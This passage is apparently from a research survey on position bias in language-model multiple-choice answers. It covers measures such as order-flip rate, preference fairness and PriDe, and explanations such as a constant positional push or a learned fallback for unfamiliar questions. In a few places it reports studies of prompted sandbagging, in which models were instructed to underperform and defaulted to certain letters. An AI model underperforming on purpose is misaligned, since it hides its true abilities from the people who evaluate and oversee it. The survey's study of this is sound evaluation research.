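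A model whose answers have low entropy may still be responding to content. In one of Cacioli's conditions, a model chose E, one of ten options, half the time, but it was still right more often on the questions that it found easy under normal instructions than on the others.

With an answer key, an evaluator can measure the effect on accuracy more directly. Zheng and colleagues calculated the model's recall for each letter, meaning its accuracy on questions whose right answer is at that letter, and took the standard deviation of the recalls. Instead, He and colleagues rotated the options and discarded the questions that a model answered correctly in every rotation. They then calculated the share of the remaining answers at each position and took the variance of those shares. With four options, the variance is 0 for an even spread and 0.1875 if every answer is at one position. Rotation makes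 this measure fair because a model that always picks the same wrong text chooses each position equally often.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) doesn't reorder the options. It fits a statistical model to the answers of many language models, with terms for each language model's preferences among positions and for how sharply it favors its top choice. This takes less computation than repeated testing, but the result again describes the language model as a whole and doesn't show which individual answers are defaults.

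### Showing the options in another order

An order flip can point to a particular question, because something other than a settled view of the content must have affected at least one of the two answers. The order-flip rate is the number of questions with a flip divided by the number tested. For questions with two options, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes this as the conflict rate and the opposite as position consistency. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, give the formula for N questions:

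position consistency = (number of questions with C⁽¹⁾ = C⁽²⁾) / N

C⁽¹⁾ and C⁽²⁾ are the model's choices under the two orders of the options. They must record the text of the chosen answer rather than its position, or a model that always picked the first option would get a perfect score.

Position consistency doesn't show which position a model favors. Labruna and colleagues therefore add preference fairness, a measure that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024:

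raw preference fairness = (rcn × irr) − (pcn × ipr)

Here pcn and rcn are the shares of choices for the first and second position, and ipr and irr are the shares of cases in which the better answer was first and second. When each pair appears in both orders, ipr and irr are both 0.5. If a model chooses the first option 80% of the time, the raw score is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3. Raw scores can range from −0.5 to 0.5, so rescaling them to run from −1 to 1 gives −0.6. Labruna and colleagues drop the sign and would report 0.6.

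The two measures are most useful together. A model that always picks the first option has a consistency of 0 and a fairness score of 1, which is the worst possible score despite the measure's name. A model that always follows content, rightly or wrongly, has a consistency of 1 and a fairness score of 0. A random guesser has a consistency of about 0.5 and a fairness score near 0, because its inconsistent answers favor neither position.

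Random variation also contributes to the flips. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a model's verdict fails to reverse when two texts swap places:

instability = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / (number of pairs)

In this formula, y_ij is the verdict when text i comes first, positive for one side and negative for the other. The paper acknowledges that the score includes both position bias and chance. An evaluator can estimate the part due to chance by repeating questions in the same order. If 10% of answers change without reordering and 30% change with it, order probably causes most of the flips, but not all.

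*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of an American law school admission test, makes three separate measurements. It compares how often a model chooses each letter with an even spread, compares accuracy before and after shuffling the options, and counts the questions on which a model gives the same answer five times out of five.

With more than two options, an evaluator can test every rotation. A question with four options takes four runs, so that each option appears in each position once. Under He and colleagues' rule, a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in every run. Random guessing then earns credit on about one question in 256, and always answering "B" earns none. The rule also penalizes slightly unstable models, since one that gets a question right 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes all four runs only 81% of the time.

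Rotating the options keeps the same neighbors together, except where the last option wraps around to the first, so it can miss effects of neighboring options. The letters also stay in order, so label and position still change together. Lelièvre and colleagues had the same problem when they moved right answers from A to D. Some of their models avoided D, but the experiment could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position.

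### Ten questions in four orders

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Two models answer ten four-option questions, with the options in all four rotations, giving 40 answers each. Model 1 answers seven questions correctly in every rotation and, on each of the other three, picks the same wrong answer wherever it appears. Model 2 answers six correctly in every rotation and picks "B" on the other four whatever the options are. In the first order, the right answers to those four questions are at A, B, C and D, one at each position, so exactly one of them is at B in every rotation.

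| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in each order | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Times it chose A, B, C, D | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6, 22, 6, 6 |
| Share of the most common position | 25% | 55% |
| Response-position entropy | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Questions with an order flip | 0 | 4 |
| Questions right in all four orders | 7 | 6 |

The two models have the same accuracy in every order, so an ordinary test would rank them equal. The entropy suggests that Model 2 has a leaning, but it is calculated over all 40 answers together, so it cannot be used to separate the six Bs that answer questions Model 2 knows from the 16 that are defaults. The order flips identify the four questions on which Model 2 defaults, but not Model 1's three false beliefs.

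### How PriDe estimates a leaning

So far the measures have used only the chosen answers. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), uses the probabilities behind them. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two things, the model's prior leaning toward that letter and its preference for the option beside it:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_content(option beside it)

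To find the prior, the researchers run a question with every rotation of its answer options. They average each letter's log probability over the rotations, then convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. Each option appears beside each letter once across the rotations, so content adds the same amount to every letter's average. The remaining differences between the letters come from the prior.

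Suppose a model choosing between two options gives A odds of 8 to 1 when Venus is at A and Mercury is at B, and odds of 2 to 1 when they swap places. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is the same as taking the square root of 8 × 2, which gives a prior of 4 to 1 in favor of A. Dividing the first odds by the prior leaves 2 to 1 in favor of Venus. The content margin, which measures how strongly the content alone favors one option over the other, is the natural logarithm of these odds, about 0.69.

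Under greedy choice this model picks "A" both times, as a model with no idea of the answer might. Its probabilities show a preference for Venus, but one too weak to overcome the prior. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) concludes from a similar analysis that if the prior is strong enough to decide every choice, averaging the choices over all orders gives chance accuracy, whatever weak preferences the model has. It also concludes that a choice against the prior suggests a strong preference for the content.

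Running every rotation of every question takes a lot of compute, so Zheng and colleagues do it for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions. They average the priors from the sample and divide the model's probabilities on the other questions by that average. When this changed an answer, the model had usually given its original answer a low probability. The estimated priors also worked reasonably well on other subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

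PriDe assumes that a model's preference for an option doesn't depend on the order of the options. That assumption fails if the model rates an option higher when it follows a weak one. PriDe also treats the leaning as the same on every question, so a study of whether leanings change with difficulty would have to test this.

The prior that Zheng and colleagues describe as a bias toward letters also includes any bias toward positions, because A is always first and B always second. They separated the two in other experiments and found that the letters mattered more than the positions for GPT-3.5-turbo. When they shuffled the letters, so that B could stand beside any option in the list, the standard deviation of the model's recalls on MMLU hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

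The result doesn't hold for every model. Removing the letters left a marked bias in llama-30B and slightly increased the bias of two Llama 2 models on some tests. Removing them also changes the task, since a model that writes out an option no longer has to match it to a letter. Some of the improvement may come from skipping that step.

### Taking the content away

A more direct approach is to remove the content and see what the model answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced content-free prompts to correct GPT-3's bias toward certain answers, and reports that the choice of prompt matters, though many work well. A common choice is to put "N/A" where the question would be. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that this can fail when the task is to decide whether one text follows from another. Putting "N/A" in place of both texts pushed the model toward "yes", probably because the two texts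 matched.

Jeong and colleagues' SCOPE shows a model thousands of prompts such as "You must choose one", each with a list of random letter strings as options. The share of choices at each position gives an estimate of the model's leaning, p₁ to pₙ. SCOPE then places right answers more often where the model rarely looks for them, with probability

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

A model that chose by position alone would be right with probability p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ, which is never more than 1/n. If it chose the four positions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it would be right about 19% of the time instead of 25%. SCOPE also replaces the letters with identical dashes, which removes label bias.

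Jeong and colleagues conclude that any score above 1/n must come from understanding. This follows only if a model favors the same answers when it cannot answer a real question as when it is given random strings. Cacioli's results cast doubt on that assumption. Two small Llama models always output "E" when asked for a random letter without any question, and always output "I" when shown only the answer format. When given real options under a nonsense question, they spread their answers almost evenly. An evaluator who measures a default with a content-free prompt therefore still has to check whether the same default appears on real questions.

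Worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a pattern that looks like a default. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 questions and their options out of random words and chose the "right" answers at random. Some models still scored above 95%, because the prompt contained five solved examples with the right answer in the same place. Those models were following the prompt's pattern rather than a standing preference. Li and colleagues found a similar effect on real questions, where five examples widened the accuracy gap of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, from 15.3 to 56.9 points. An evaluator looking for a model's own default should leave the examples out, or at least spread their answers evenly across positions.

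### Two hard cases

A default can be correct by chance. In the invented test, Model 2 gets one of its four unknown questions right in every rotation because the right answer is at B. That answer is still a default, since the model would have picked B wherever the right answer was, and a researcher who looked for defaults only among wrong answers would miss it. But not every B from this model is a default. On a known question whose answer is Venus, the model picks B when Venus is there, but it would still pick Venus if Venus were moved to another position.

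A habit spread over several letters is harder to classify. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) again told a model to underperform, using 2,000 questions with ten options each. The model chose E 51.2% of the time, followed by F and G. After Cacioli rotated the options, it chose E 49.9% of the time, and the other shares barely changed. But it chose the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37.3% of the questions. If it had picked letters at random in those proportions, they would have matched about 31% of the time.

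The habit was therefore stable across the batch but hard to predict for any one question. According to Cacioli, changing the text beside each letter slightly changes the whole calculation, which can change a model's answer from E to F even if it is mostly following position. These count as default answers if the definition covers a fixed set of favored letters as well as a single one. A researcher using that definition should check whether answers stay within the set after the options are reordered, not only whether the same letter repeats.

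If the habit covered all ten letters equally, the entropy would be close to 1 and the flips would look like those of a random guesser. The habit would count as a default only if a rule unrelated to content predicted the letters, such as answering A, B, C and so on in order. A model that receives each question in a new conversation can't follow that rule, because it has no record of its previous answer.

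## Why difficulty might produce default answers

A model has no effort to save, so Krosnick's theory of satisficing cannot explain why it might give default answers more often on hard questions, but two other mechanisms could. The model might have a slight bias toward one position on every question, which would determine its answer only when the question's content provided little guidance. Or training might have taught it to give a particular answer to questions it doesn't recognize. Both mechanisms would produce more default answers on hard questions, but they would affect different hard questions, and a developer would have to make different changes to remove the defaults.

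### A constant push toward one position

Take a question with two options. Let m be the content margin in favor of one of them. Call that one the better option for short, although it may be wrong. Now add a constant push b, the same on every question, to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. When the better option is first, the model picks it with probability

P(first) = σ(m + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

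When the better option is second, the push works against it, so the model picks it with probability σ(m − b). A push of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the first option by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The table shows how often the model would pick the better option with a push of this size.

| Content margin m | Better option first | Better option second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 5 points |
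| 0.3 | 69.0% | 45.0% | 24 points |
| 0 (neither is better, so follow either one) | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24 points |

The same push moves the result by 5 percentage points when the margin is wide and by 24 when it is narrow. Under greedy choice, the model gives an order flip whenever m is smaller than b and never when m is larger. A test of this model on 100 questions with a margin of 3 and 100 with a margin of 0.3 would show no order flips in the first set and 100 in the second. The model would seem to have changed its strategy, although it did the same calculation on all 200 questions.

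A constant push should therefore produce order effects on questions where the options are nearly tied, which are only some of the questions a model gets wrong. When a model firmly holds a false belief, it favors the wrong answer by a wide margin, so a push of 0.5 would rarely change the answer.

With two options, this is the formula behind PriDe, since multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms. The earlier example, in which a prior of 4 to 1 outweighed a content preference of 2 to 1, has b = 1.39 and m = 0.69. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for models that judge which of two texts is better. Here m is the difference between the texts' scores, and each judge has its own b. They trace the formula to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and apply it to more than 410,000 judgments by 21 language models. Their method assumes that each judge's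 b is constant, so their results can't be used as evidence that b is constant.

Judges differ in how strongly a text's position pushes their verdicts, and in which direction. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the effects of preference and position on three models' verdicts. DeepSeek and Qwen leaned slightly toward the second text but still tended to favor the better one, while a lean toward the first text dominated Nemotron's verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, shown in both orders. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. If the judges chose greedily under a constant push, these would be the shares of pairs on which the judge's preference between the summaries was weaker than the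 push. But a judge that chose at random would also pick the same position twice on about half the pairs, so the 53% alone doesn't establish a strong push.

A strong push can also make a model look less competent than it is. If m is 1, the model would pick the better option 73% of the time without a push. With a push of 3, it picks that option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *OSCAR* (2026) gives a formula for this loss when the options are about equally good. Averaging over the two orders keeps a fraction 1 − D² of the effect of content, where D is the difference between how often the model picks the first position and how often it picks the second. A push of 4 makes D about 0.96 and leaves 7% of the effect. In *OSCAR*'s simulation, a statistical model without a term for position estimated a judge's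 sensitivity to quality at 0.08 when the true value was 1.

### When order overrides a real preference

Order effects would do little harm if they only broke ties between equally good options. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested whether they do more than that by asking GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two resumes, or the better of two colors for a child's room. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colors, whichever color was there.

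This result fits a model with no preference or one whose preference is weaker than the push toward a position. Yin and colleagues give an example of how to tell the two apart. One option has a value of 5, the other has a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the option in first position always wins. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to that option's value, the 5.1 option wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second. Over both orders it wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

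Yin and colleagues therefore repeated each comparison 600 times at temperature 1, putting each option first half the time. In eight of the twelve pairs of colors and five of the twelve pairs of resumes, the model chose one option significantly more often, in 54% to 66% of trials. So at temperature 0, the order of the options could lead a model to pick the one it chose less often when the order was balanced.

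These results fit the constant push well. It predicts that a model will choose the worse option, despite preferring the better one, whenever the worse option is in the favored position and the margin is above zero but smaller than the push. Yin and colleagues' own example is also a constant push, expressed in different units.

The margins may not have been small. Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, and in the first 100 of those 600 comparisons it chose the second position 84% of the time. These figures imply that it chose hot pink about 31% of the time when it came first and 99% when it came second. The formula then gives a margin of about 1.9 for hot pink and a push of about 2.7 toward the second position. Without the push, the model would have chosen hot pink about 87% of the time. The estimate is rough, because a small error in the 99% changes it considerably, but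 it shows that a model can strongly prefer one color and still choose it only 65% of the time.

Yin and colleagues deliberately selected pairs in which neither option always won, so the study couldn't show order effects fading as one option became clearly better. The choices also have no right answers, so they don't show where a model's competence ends.

### A push that changes direction

Another finding by Yin and colleagues does contradict a single constant b. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared options within each level. Models tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. In the color tests, Claude 4 Sonnet chose the first option 91% of the time at the highest level and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time at the levels below. If the two colors in each pair were equally good, b would have to be 2.3, −1.7, −3.2 and −3.9 at the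 four levels to produce these shares.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, so they favor the first option if it is above the standard and disfavor it if it is below. They add that this doesn't explain why some models favored the middle of three options. For instance, GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 always picked the middle option when choosing among eggshell white, antique white and ivory.

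Other features of the content can matter too. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports order effects in judges when only one of two texts displayed what looked like citations. When both texts were identical and plain, the judges called every pair a tie. The study takes this as evidence that their position bias depends on the citations. But the judges could declare ties, which may have hidden a bias that would have decided a forced choice.

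The constant push is therefore best treated as a first approximation. Within one kind of question, b may be steady enough for narrow margins to explain most order effects. But a researcher who assumes the same b for every kind of question could mistake a change in the push for a change in competence. For example, a set of hard questions might happen to have weaker options than a set of easy ones, which could reverse the push for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

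### The optimal constant solution

The other explanation begins with a study of networks much simpler than chatbots. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, asked what neural networks predict when they receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike their training data. The common view was that such predictions are erratic and overconfident. Kang and colleagues found that they often drift toward one constant output instead, and that this output is close to what they call the optimal constant solution. It is the single output f that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

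f* = the f that minimizes [L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)] / N

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct labels of the N training examples, and L is the loss, the penalty for error that training reduces. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant output is the share of each label in the training data. If the right answers in training were 20% A, 40% B, 25% C and 15% D, a network that received no information about the questions would minimize its loss by giving the letters those probabilities every time. Under greedy choice, which always picks the most probable letter, it would answer B to every question, although B was right in fewer than half of the training examples.

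Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on altered or unusual inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of objects the networks had seen only in photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the test set was to distinguish, the closer the networks' outputs came to the optimal constant solution.

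The evidence is weakest for text. The only text was Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to increase the difference from the training data. Networks tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the outputs closer to a constant.

### Why the input fades and the constants remain

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and usually adds a bias term, a learned value that is the same for every input. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were useful in training. An unusual input contains fewer of those patterns, so the weights pass on a smaller signal, which shrinks further with each later layer. By the end, the bias terms make up most of the output.

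Kang and colleagues checked each step in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened and matched the weights less well. They then calculated that if the signal in a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants, each network's output would be close to the optimal constant solution.

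They also analyzed a simplified network mathematically and found that its final bias term depends on the labels of the training examples that the network only just classifies correctly. This term approximates the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, so the drift toward that constant isn't guaranteed.

The pattern failed in two of their tests. Images of digits altered to mislead the classifier produced stronger signals than normal images and moved its output further from the constant. The output of a network that estimates age from photographs moved toward the constant when the faces were blurred but away from it when they were speckled with noise. Its estimates were higher for speckled faces, perhaps because it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore happen to contain a pattern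 that the network responds to strongly, which causes a confident error instead of a default answer.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that a classifier trained on everyday objects had internal representations closer to zero for photographs of house numbers than for everyday objects. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives the same shrinkage for an idealized network late in training, with the output becoming uniform across the labels. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies a network that makes predictions from tables of data and, like most language models, is a transformer. It proves that all sufficiently strange inputs get the same prediction if each one makes the network weigh its stored examples almost equally.

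*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that networks without limits on their output, such as some that predict a quantity from a few numbers, can instead produce ever more extreme values. A classifier's probabilities can't do this because they must sum to 1, and many networks also rescale their internal signals. According to the paper, a drift toward a constant is more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

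A hard exam question differs from a speckled face because it is written in ordinary English with four ordinary options, and only the fact it asks about is unfamiliar. The 2023 study therefore doesn't establish how a language model responds to such a question.

### Teaching a model to guess B or C

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this case. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want. Some of those examples will involve facts that the model never learned. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model can't easily learn to answer these examples individually, but it can learn what their answers have in common. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

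P_unf = the P that minimizes the sum of L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

P is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, the same for every question, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. The formula is the same as the optimal constant solution, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. On this account, a model's fallback depends only on how its developers treated the questions it couldn't answer.

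To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B twice on questions from MMLU. In one version, the target answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the familiar questions still had evenly spread answers, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On the unfamiliar questions, a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25% has an average loss of ln 4, about 1.39, while one that gives B and C 50% each has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The model can therefore halve its loss on these questions by learning how often each letter is correct, without learning any of the facts they ask about.

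When new questions were familiar, both models put most of their probability on the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever letter was correct. The second model had learned a default answer, which it used mainly on questions it lacked the knowledge to answer.

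In an experiment with open-ended trivia questions, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. Another was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions. Only the first gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. How often a model sees an answer in training therefore matters less than which questions the answer is paired with.

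The measure of unfamiliarity is imperfect because it can rate a question as less familiar when the model is confidently wrong than when it is guessing. For MMLU, the measure was the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to the right letter. A model that gave each letter 25% would score 1.39, while one that strongly favored a wrong letter and gave the right one only 2% would score 3.9. The least familiar group may therefore contain many confident errors. Kang and colleagues also note that their theory covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar, and that they fine-tuned each model for one specific task.

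### When guessing pays better than abstaining

Developers also fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, which assigns rewards to the model's own answers instead of training it to copy target answers. Kang and colleagues let a model answer A to D or abstain with E, and they used two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The schemes differed only in the reward for abstaining, which was −3 in one and 0 in the other.

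A blind guess among four letters earns an average of

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

Random guessing scores between −3 and 0 on average. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random more often, while the model that could abstain without losing points did so more often.

If a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong answer loses 3, a model with probability p of being right scores an average of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, by answering. Answering therefore gives a higher average score than abstaining for any p above zero if abstaining loses 3 points, but only for p above 60% if abstaining scores zero. Ordinary marking also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training and evaluation of this kind teach models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

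Rewards don't determine which letter a model chooses when it guesses. If the right answers are spread evenly across the letters, always choosing B earns the same average reward, −1.75, as choosing at random. A model fine-tuned by rewards alone could therefore keep or even acquire a favorite letter without losing reward. Kang and colleagues' model guessed at random, but the reward scheme didn't require it to. Supervised fine-tuning on evenly spread answers, by contrast, penalizes a model that gives B too much probability.

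### Balanced labels can leave a model without a favorite

If training sets the fallback, default answers don't have to concentrate on one letter. A model fine-tuned on evenly spread answers may give all four letters almost the same probability when it can't work out the answer. Its sampled answers would then have a response-position entropy close to 1, and an overseer looking for an overused letter would find none. Uneven training answers would make one letter noticeably more common, and a model trained to abstain would answer "I don't know" or E.

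Greedy decoding always selects the most probable answer. If the fallback gives each letter 25% and a constant bias raises B slightly, the model will answer B whenever it uses the fallback. The two explanations can therefore combine, with the unfamiliar question removing the effect of content and the bias determining the letter.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers' training answers are balanced. They may not be when a model writes the training questions. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) found that GPT-4o put the right answer at B or C in about 80% of the questions it wrote. Ten models in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) also placed right answers unevenly, and most favored A in mathematics. A developer can easily correct this by shuffling the options before training.

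Uneven shares of answer letters in the training data can't fully explain why models favor certain letters. Zheng and colleagues expected models trained on the same data to prefer the same letters, but found no consistent pattern within the Llama and Llama 2 families. They suggest that model size, the order of the training data and training settings also affect which letters a model prefers. This is some evidence against a fallback learned only from the share of each letter. However, models of different sizes also find different questions unfamiliar, so they might learn different blind guesses from the same data.

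The later studies closest to the B-and-C experiment tested somewhat different things. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. It measured how quickly they learned the unknown facts and how often they then made errors on other questions, but not whether those errors shared a default. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model trained on facts about 64,000 invented people also gave answers about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident in those answers than in answers about people it was trained on, as would be expected if it were using a fallback. But the study suggests that similar people in the training data may have influenced the answers, in which case they were not purely blind guesses.

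### What researchers have found inside models

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a network that would push a model towards a default answer or make it fall back on one. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds of neuron in the last layer. Both act on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

Entropy neurons reduce all the logits by about the same factor, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top choice. In the two-option formula, this would shrink m and b together. With m = 0.3 and b = 0.5, for example, halving both lowers the probability of the first option from 69% to 60%, so it remains more likely than the second. This drop in confidence therefore doesn't create a default under greedy choice.

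Token frequency neurons are closer to a fallback. They raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, moved closer to the overall token frequencies as the model became less certain. This resembles the optimal constant solution, since token frequencies are the best prediction for a model that can't see the preceding text.

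However, one of these neurons moved Pythia's output toward the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model was already predicting them too often. Stolfo and colleagues studied ordinary text, so it is uncertain whether such neurons affect the choice between option letters. "A" is also a common English word, but its frequency in books and web pages may matter little after "Answer:".

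Evidence about the letters themselves comes from GPT-2, a very old and weak model that tends to answer "A". *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced this partly to attention heads near the end of the network, which are components that draw information from earlier in the text. In one example, when processing the final colon of the prompt, the model drew more on the letter "A" than on "B", the right answer. This looks like a push toward "A", but GPT-2 would be unable to work out the answers to most exam questions.

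*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove the push. It studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and looked for internal signals that represented the position of the chosen answer. Removing these signals from a model based on DeBERTa cut the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points on mathematics questions. For one of the Llama-based models, it made almost no difference (7.6 before and 7.7 after). Some models therefore seem to have a separable push, while in others the bias either has another source or is mixed with the content.

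None of this work compares how strongly a model is pushed toward a default answer on questions it can answer and on questions it can't. Wong and colleagues separated choosing an option from attaching its letter, but they leave open how much of position bias comes from attaching the letter and how much from a lack of knowledge.

### Telling the two explanations apart

More defaults on hard items would fit either explanation. The following observations would help to separate them.

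| Observation | If the push is constant | If the model has learned a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Lean toward a position, in log-odds, on easy and hard items | The same on both | Stronger or different on unfamiliar items |
| Familiar options that are almost equally good | Many order flips | Few order flips |
| Which wrong option a default selects | Usually one that the content made plausible | Possibly one that the model would otherwise rule out |
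| New target answers for unfamiliar training items only | The lean changes on all items, if at all | The lean changes on unfamiliar items |

Yin and colleagues' results favor the push. A model has seen the words "beige" and "off-white" many times, so the choice between them is close but familiar, and the order effects were still very strong. The trivia experiment favors the fallback, because two models saw "I don't know" equally often, and a push that depended only on that frequency would have been the same in both.

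In the B-and-C experiment, accurate answers to familiar questions don't prove that the push toward B and C was absent on those questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine-tuned model gave B and C 49% each on unfamiliar questions and A and D 1% each. A constant push of ln 49, about 3.9, on every question could produce the same result. On a familiar question with the answer A, the model would still choose A if the content favored it by more than 3.9, as it might for a well-known fact.

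Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changes low-confidence answers. This would happen whether or not the push is constant, because removing a mild prior can only change an answer when another option is close behind. They also got similar priors whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. Both samples would have contained roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions, so this doesn't show that the prior is the same for easy and hard questions.

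The most direct test would estimate the lean separately at each level of difficulty. A researcher could group the questions by how often *other* models fail them and compare PriDe's average estimate in each group. The groups would also need options of similar quality and length, or the test could pick up the reversals that Yin and colleagues found. If the lean stayed the same while the margins shrank, a constant push would be enough to explain the extra defaults. If the lean grew or moved to another letter on the hardest questions, the explanation would have to include something more, such as a learned fallback.

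## Do position-driven answers concentrate on hard items when models answer at once?

When models answer at once, the order of the options changes their choice more often on questions they get wrong than on questions they get right. Studies have pointed this way since 2023. There is much weaker evidence that a model's answers concentrate on one position when the questions become too hard for it, which this doesn't imply. In the largest relevant set of ordinary exam answers, two small models got most questions wrong and still spread their answers over all ten letters.

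### Uncertainty between the leading options

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They used the answer key to look for orders of the options that made a model answer correctly and orders that made it answer incorrectly. The sensitivity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy they could reach, which is the share of questions the model gets right in one order and wrong in another.

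| Test | GPT-4 accuracy in the usual order | GPT-4 gap (points) | InstructGPT accuracy in the usual order | InstructGPT gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 84.3% | 22.9 | 72.3% | 43.1 |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 13.1 | 64.0% | 74.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 53.0 | 33.0% | 70.0 |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 41.8 | 44.8% | 66.5 |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 24.8 | 48.6% | 50.6 |

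The gap tends to be larger where the model makes more errors. Across the ten combinations of model and test, the correlation between the gap and the error rate is about 0.81. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka point out exceptions. For example, GPT-4 did worse in law than in chemistry, but its gap in law was much smaller.

Some of this correlation is automatic. A question that a model answers correctly in every order adds nothing to the gap or the error rate, while one that flips adds to the gap and is wrong in some orders. The gap is also a poor measure of defaults, because random guessing would make it huge. A random guesser shown a four-option question in all 24 orders would be right at least once and wrong at least once more than 99% of the time.

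Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that the order of the options matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right and also has a bias that favors one of their positions. Part of their evidence for the uncertainty is that more than 60% of the questions that were sensitive to order in GPT-4 were also sensitive in InstructGPT. But InstructGPT was sensitive on 43% to 74% of all questions, so chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 60%. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models said "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure would be more informative if compared with the share of "yes" answers on questions that weren't sensitive to order.

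Their experiments with the leading options are more convincing. They had each model rank the options, then kept only the top two, in their original order. GPT-4's accuracy on the commonsense questions barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.2%, which suggests that the weaker options had little influence on its choices. They then restored the full list but placed the top two where the order would most favor one of them. On three of the tests, this alone reproduced 42% to 63% of GPT-4's sensitivity gap. When they instead fixed the top two in the positions that reduced the bias most and shuffled only the other options, 10% to 23% of the gap remained.

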